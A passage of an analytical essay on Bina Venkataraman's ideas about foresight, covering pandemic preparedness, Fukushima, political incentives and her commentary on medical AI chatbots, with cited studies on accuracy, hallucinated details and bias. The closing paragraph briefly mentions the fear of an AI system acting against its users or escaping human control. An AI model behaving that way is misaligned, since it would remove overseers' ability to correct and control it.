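One reason may be the kind of exercise. ASRN's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* distinguishes tabletop games, in which people discuss what they would do, from functional exercises, in which they move real supplies and treat pretend patients. Tabletop games cost less, but they don't reveal problems such as expired masks. Even a good game can come too late. *When reality outruns imagination* (2020) is a designer's account of a pandemic game that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded in 2009 but that real events overtook.

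South Korea had prepared for an outbreak by changing its laws as well as by running an exercise. In December 2019 its disease control agency rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus in a family returning from China. The country had already changed its laws after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015. When COVID-19 arrived, officials therefore had the legal power to approve tests quickly and trace patients' contacts.

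### Heirlooms that belong to no one

Venkataraman applies her idea of the heirloom to whole communities. She told GBH that a society can protect something like a national park with funding, institutions and norms, and that it becomes part of the culture as each generation uses it. She told Scott that laws and resources are not enough without this use. A politician who called the Grand Canyon a waste of money would face an outcry, she said, because generations of families have memories of it. Scott traces the idea to the law professor Edith Brown Weiss, who argued that each generation owes the next a fair share of what it inherited.

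Her working example is a group of lobster fishermen on Mexico's Pacific coast, who have protected their harvest for nearly a century by measuring the catch and leaving breeding animals in the sea. Their cooperatives hold exclusive rights from the government, which helps because outsiders can't legally take what the fishermen leave. But the communities can't control the ocean's temperature, and marine heat waves have cut some of their catches in the past decade.

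People also take time to grow attached to a place, and the law has to protect it until they do. President Obama created the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah in 2016. Donald Trump cut it by about 85% a year later, despite loud protests, and Joe Biden restored it in 2021. The Grand Canyon, which Congress made a national park in 1919, has had a century of visitors to defend it, but an aquifer may never have such defenders because families don't visit aquifers.

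### The Globe's editorial and the talks

Venkataraman spoke about her book at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco on January 15, 2020. The foundation's page for the talk, *Long-Term Thinking in a Distracted World* (Venkataraman, 2020), describes practical tactics drawn from her work in policy, climate strategy and journalism. Eight days later, the World Health Organization told all governments to prepare for the new coronavirus, according to *Donald Trump*, Yamey's editorial in the medical journal BMJ.

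On March 30 the Globe's editorial board published "A president unfit for a pandemic." The editorial gave the board's view, but she led the page, and the reasoning is close to hers. In a passage reprinted as The Boston Globe's *Donald Trump chose market over lives* (2020), the board wrote that the crisis demanded a leader who would put the country's well-being above "near-term stock market returns" and his own re-election. It called the reach of the virus in the United States "a colossal failure of leadership" and said much of the coming harm was preventable. AlterNet's *‘Colossal failure of leadership’* (2020) quotes the board's list of what the government should have done, including quick testing and contact tracing, as in South Korea, and the manufacture of scarce medical supplies. HuffPost reported that the editorial ended by calling for a reckoning in November.

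Later events support much of the comparison with South Korea. Both countries confirmed their first cases at about the same time in January 2020. By the end of the year, about 900 people had died in South Korea, or 17 per million, and about 350,000 in the United States, or more than 1,000 per million. Delay was harmful because infections grew exponentially. If cases double every three and a half days, waiting a week means four times as many. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that if Americans had begun the same distancing measures one week earlier, they would have avoided roughly half the deaths reported by early May.

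It is less clear how much of this one man caused. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and regulators were slow to let other laboratories make their own. Britain, Italy and Spain also had very high death rates that spring, under quite different leaders.

In *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking*, Venkataraman wrote that Trump didn't take the pandemic seriously because he failed to imagine the deaths and economic damage and paid attention to stock prices and polls instead. Failing to imagine the harm is a different fault from paying attention to other things. In recordings released in September 2020, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in early February that the virus was deadlier than flu, and in March that he liked to play it down to avoid a panic. He could apparently imagine the danger, at least roughly, so a more vivid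 picture of it might have changed little.

In late March, Venkataraman told Scott that "there has to be accountability" for the national failure. She had advised people to imagine good futures, and she now suggested that those stuck at home work toward one by saving money or keeping in touch with older people. By September 30, when she gave an online talk for the Metcalf Institute, more than 200,000 Americans had died of Covid-19. In its announcement of the talk, the institute asked whether people can do better "even amid urgent crises" and promised examples from Pompeii to Fukushima.

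Her commencement address at the University of Southern California, on May 14, 2021, was more about courage than about tools. *A commencement two years in the making begins* (Schmidt, 2021) reports her story of covering Senator Ted Kennedy's opposition to an offshore wind farm as a young journalist. Kennedy was furious and called just about every editor at the paper, but she refused to back down. The Daily Trojan's *Week-long commencement celebrates classes of 2020 and 2021* quotes her urging the graduates to imagine "things that others can't see." She had used almost the same words to praise Hirai, who also had to argue with opponents, in his case people who saw no need for the expense.

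### Cases chosen after the outcome

Hirai makes a good story because the tsunami came. Suppose 100 coastal towns each spend $10 million on a sea wall, and each has a 10% chance of a flood that would do $200 million of damage without the wall. About ten of the walls will be needed, and they will save $2 billion in total, twice what all 100 cost. The walls are a good investment, but a visit to a single town won't show how good. A writer who visits one of the ten will report that foresight paid for itself 20 times over, while one who visits any of the other 90 will find an unused wall and taxpayers angry about the expense.

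False alarms also matter when judging Venkataraman's advice to imagine terrible futures and act early. In 1976 the American government feared a repeat of the 1918 flu and vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare paralyzing illness.

Warnings written down beforehand are better evidence, and there were many before COVID-19. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) cites an international panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned in autumn 2019 of "a cycle of panic and neglect" and estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost $3 trillion. There was also a warning before the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 Tepco's own engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, but executives asked for more study and built nothing. Japanese judges have since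 disagreed about what that calculation proved. A Tokyo court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. A higher court reversed the order in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster with enough certainty to be required to shut down the plant.

Venkataraman told Scott that good foresight also takes wisdom, but we tend to call a judgment wise once we know how things turned out.

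### Leaders who gain from waiting

Tepco's executives had a reason to set their forecast aside, because strengthening the plant would have been expensive and might have meant closing it temporarily. Politicians often have a similar reason not to prepare. Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential votes and found that voters rewarded the party in power for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. A president seeking re-election therefore has more to gain from relief, even though they estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

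Venkataraman knows this, and in the TED talk she complains that we celebrate leaders for the disaster they just cleaned up. She also praises states that have freed elections from the immediate interests of campaign donors. In the profile, she urges readers to vote and campaign for rules that favor looking ahead. But this reply depends on voters, who gave no credit for prevention in Healy and Malhotra's data.

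Voters sometimes punish neglect once its results are visible. Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth (2021) found that Trump lost votes in 2020 where COVID-19 cases were high, and estimated that he would probably have won with 5% fewer cases. If so, a longer view would have served his own interests better than watching the polls and the stock market did. But a leader who expects to leave office before the damage appears does not have this incentive to plan ahead.

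In the Gulf, by contrast, commercial snapper fishermen voted for catch shares by a large majority, and those with a record of past catches received the shares free. The government in effect compensated the people who could have blocked the plan, and latecomers now have to buy or lease shares.

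## Her commentary on artificial intelligence since 2023

Venkataraman's *Can AI solve medical mysteries?* appeared in the Washington Post on November 15, 2023. She argued that large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language, could help people with rare diseases find out what they have. About 30 million Americans have a rare disease.

Her opening example was a boy with chronic pain whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors. The mother put his medical information into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place, causing the cord to stretch as a child grows. A neurosurgeon in Michigan then confirmed that the boy had underlying spina bifida, which an operation could help. Venkataraman thought patients could use chatbots to come up with possible causes for their doctors to consider.

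Venkataraman's niece was born with floppy muscles and had difficulty sucking, both classic signs of Prader-Willi syndrome, according to *Have a medical mystery?*, a summary of the column by the health care research firm Advisory Board. Doctors didn't test for the syndrome until the girl was five. It affects roughly one baby in 15,000, so most pediatricians never see a newborn with it.

The niece's doctors didn't know something that was in any genetics textbook. This is an unusual problem for Venkataraman, who had argued in her book that people usually fail to act on what they already know. A chatbot trained on those textbooks can help with the niece's problem, but it would do much less for a business leader who has read the drought forecast and is putting off action until the quarter ends.

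Rare diseases offer many chances for this kind of help. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a program of the National Institutes of Health, takes patients whom other doctors couldn't diagnose. Expert reviewers can diagnose as many as 11% of those referred each year just by closely reading their lab results and doctors' notes. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who leads the network's coordinating center, was training a language model to do that reading faster. He was working with Matt Might, a computer scientist whose son died of a rare disease. Venkataraman also described SHEPHERD, a Harvard system that looks for patients with similar conditions and for the genes that might be responsible.

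### One boy and many other patients

The boy's story has the same weakness as Venkataraman's story about the engineer at Onagawa, because people told both after they had turned out well. Parents who typed in an MRI report and got a wrong answer had no reason to call a journalist.

Even an accurate chatbot will make many wrong suggestions if most of its users are healthy or have a common illness. Suppose 100,000 people ask about a symptom, and 100 of them have a particular rare disease. The chatbot suggests the disease to 90 of those 100, and also to 5% of everyone else, which is 4,995 people. Fewer than 2% of the people who get the suggestion have the disease.

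Now suppose a specialist clinic uses the same chatbot on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. It again finds 90 of them, and it wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so two out of three of its suggestions are now right. Venkataraman's case for AI is therefore stronger for patients like the network's, whom doctors have already examined at length, than for the people she describes looking up a cough.

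Some hospitals now use AI in roughly this way. At a children's hospital in Ottawa, an algorithm called ThinkRare searches records for patients who may have a rare disease that nobody has looked for. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, and about 70% of the patients doctors followed up at its prompting turned out to have a rare disease. The number of patients is small, but they weren't chosen because their cases ended well.

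### Doctors and AI on the same cases

Venkataraman wrote in 2023 that "we don't yet know how much we can trust" AI with a diagnosis. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared the diagnostic accuracy of its MAI-DxO system with that of generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

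Both the system and the physicians had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor does with a new patient, which is harder than picking an answer after reading a complete case. In Microsoft's first paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues reported that MAI-DxO scored up to 85.5%. The doctors averaged only 20%, but the researchers had barred them from using search engines or reference works. The physicians in the October 2026 study could look things up, so their 36% is a fairer figure.

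Simulated patients are still easier to deal with than real ones, who forget symptoms and miss appointments. Harvard Medical School's *AI and the Future of Medicine* describes another study in Science, from April 2026, that partly answers this objection. Arjun Manrai and his colleagues found that a large language model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, some of which used data from real emergency patients. Harvard presents the results as grounds for trials of AI in real-time patient care.

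The results for rare diseases are less impressive. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek site To Vima describes a test of two chatbots on 90 complex rare-disease cases that doctors had eventually solved. The chatbots got 13% and 10% right (about 12 and 9 patients), while doctors had diagnosed 5.6% (about 5 patients) by reviewing the patients' records.

Newer models would probably score higher. But doctors often need a genetic test to confirm a rare disease, and a model can't find a test result that isn't in the file. SHEPHERD works on the genetic evidence. Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) reported that it ranked the right gene first for 40% of the patients they tested.

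### When patients ask the questions

Venkataraman's first worry was that people would trust chatbots more than medical professionals. That trust could be misplaced even if the chatbot is usually right, because its accuracy also depends on what the patient tells it.

In a study published in Nature Medicine, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than those who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right answer from the several that a chatbot offered.

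Those models were from 2024, and a chatbot that asks better questions could close much of the gap. The boy's mother was also an unusually good user. She had years of records, knew her son's habits and took the answer to a surgeon.

Doctors can also waste a chatbot's advice by trusting it too little. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians a set of difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must often have ignored or misused its advice.

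Her second worry was invented evidence, for example about vaccine safety. Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up test, symptom or disease, and gave them to six language models. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers treated the invented detail as real, and often elaborated on it. Adding a warning to the instructions cut the average from 66% to 44%. These models are also old now, but the experiment shows how a chatbot can mislead the kind of person Venkataraman had in mind, someone who arrives with a false belief.

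### Four proposals for medical chatbots

According to Advisory Board's summary, Venkataraman proposed four remedies. Governments should make companies disclose the data behind any commercial chatbot that people use for medical advice, and should protect patients' privacy by regulating AI that uses health records. Independent researchers should evaluate the chatbots' advice. Medical boards and associations should certify particular models so that patients know which ones to trust.

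She wanted disclosure because the medical literature may cover some groups of people much better than others, and a model trained on it could amplify that bias. Some governments have since adopted disclosure rules for AI in general. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar requirement.

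A patient would learn little from a summary of billions of web pages, however. Researchers can find bias more directly by testing the model. Zack and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-4 to invent a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans, and nearly all the patients it produced were Black. A doctor who learned from such examples might miss the disease in patients who aren't Black. The researchers found this bias without seeing the training data, which suggests that independent evaluation is the more useful of the two proposals. Disclosure can still help explain a bias once someone has found it.

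Privacy has become more pressing since the column. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but it generally doesn't apply when a mother pastes her son's records into a consumer chatbot. That gap once concerned a few determined parents. It could now affect many people, because in January 2026 OpenAI introduced a health section of ChatGPT to which users can connect their medical records. Some state laws go further than HIPAA. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, covers health information that consumers give to ordinary companies.

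Certification would be the hardest of the four to carry out. A doctor licensed by a medical board changes little in a year, but companies replace their models every few months, so a certificate for the ChatGPT of November 2023 would describe a product that no longer exists. A board could address this by running a private set of test cases on every new version. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on using AI responsibly and announced plans for a voluntary certification. Their plan concerns how health care organizations use AI, whereas Venkataraman wanted a seal that patients at home could look for.

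A seal might also worsen the first problem she worries about, by giving people who trust chatbots too readily an official reason to do so. Even a good model gives bad advice to someone who leaves out the main symptom. Boards could reduce this risk by testing chatbots with ordinary people, as Bean and colleagues did.

When the column appeared, President Biden had just signed an executive order that told the health department to set up an AI task force and a central system for tracking harm from AI in health care. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Venkataraman had asked for rules that would outlast a news cycle, but a new president can revoke an executive order.

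### Machines that seem human

According to Advisory Board, Venkataraman ended the column by writing that the sick most need "compassion, curiosity and care," which humans "at their best" still provide better than machines.

There was already evidence against the part about compassion. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 patient questions that physicians had answered on an online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know which answers came from ChatGPT rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the physicians' replies. The physicians were not at their best, since they were unpaid and writing short answers to strangers, and the raters were not the patients. But most patients don't get doctors at their best either, and chatbots don't work under time pressure.

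She returned to the subject on May 29, 2024, in the Washington Post podcast episode *Do we actually want AI that seems human?* She and her fellow columnists Josh Tyrangiel and Amanda Ripley discussed whether people need a clearer line between technology and themselves. By then she had also written a column called "When technology of the future traps people in the past." In June 2025 she joined the episode on AI companions mentioned earlier, which the Post introduced by asking whether AI can truly substitute for human relationships. The published descriptions of the two episodes don't include her answers to these questions.

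The question about companions suits her way of thinking, because an AI companion offers comfort now and any harm would come later. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and saw other people less. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the second result doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Neither study lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use.

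### Judgment and cost-cutting at work

Venkataraman has also taken her ideas about AI to business audiences. Stern Strategy Group, the bureau that books her speeches, advertises a talk called "How to Avoid the Trap of Short-Term Thinking on AI," in which she warns leaders against adopting AI just for the immediate savings. The bureau quotes her as saying that AI should complement human judgment rather than impair it. Its material is promotional and presents her advice without evidence.

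Some evidence does support the worry about judgment. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centers in Poland, before and after the centers introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before the introduction and 22% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, and something else may have changed at the same time. But if doctors do lose skill this way, human review becomes a weaker safeguard because reviewers are less able to notice mistakes. Catherine Brownstein, a researcher at Boston Children's Hospital, which uses an OpenAI model on cases that have stumped its clinicians, told Good Morning America that "a human has to review everything that the AI does."

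Savings from AI can act as a near-term metric, like the step count that led Venkataraman's friend past the bakery. A law firm might stop hiring ten junior lawyers a year because AI can now do their research. It would save their salaries immediately, but in ten years it would have nobody ready to become a partner. Whether this is short-sighted depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If AI can do the partners' work by then, the firm would have trained people for jobs that no longer existed. Because AI is improving so fast, the firm can't assume that the patient choice is the wise one.

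Venkataraman recommends planning for several possible futures. In the bureau's material from February 2026, she says people need to imagine different scenarios for society and consider AI's possible trajectories, "so that neither we nor what we care about becomes obsolete." The law firm, for example, could hire four juniors instead of ten and reconsider the number every year. It would save less than its boldest rivals but could still change course. In Stern Strategy Group's version from three months earlier, she spoke of putting "people and human values at the center," while the newer wording is more about whether organizations survive. An agency may adjust its pitch for many reasons, so the difference is weak evidence that she changed her mind.

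She now passes on some of this caution to journalists. Her Pulitzer Center courses are part of its free AI Spotlight Series, which gives priority to journalists from the Global South and communities underrepresented in the media. Editors learn to question pitches about AI, recognize clichés and avoid both hype and needless alarm. Other journalists, led by Karen Hao, designed the courses, so the syllabus is weak evidence of Venkataraman's own opinions.

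In the medical column, she wrote that preventing a dystopian future "hinges on discernment in how and when we use AI." That makes users responsible for the outcome, which is reasonable for a patient with a chatbot or a manager with a budget. It is less suited to the fear that an AI system might act against its users' wishes or escape human control, since a careful user could do little about that. One could infer from her book that she would want governments to rehearse such a failure and make rules before it happened, as she wanted them to do for pandemics, but neither the column nor her advice to businesses commits her to a view of how likely the danger is.
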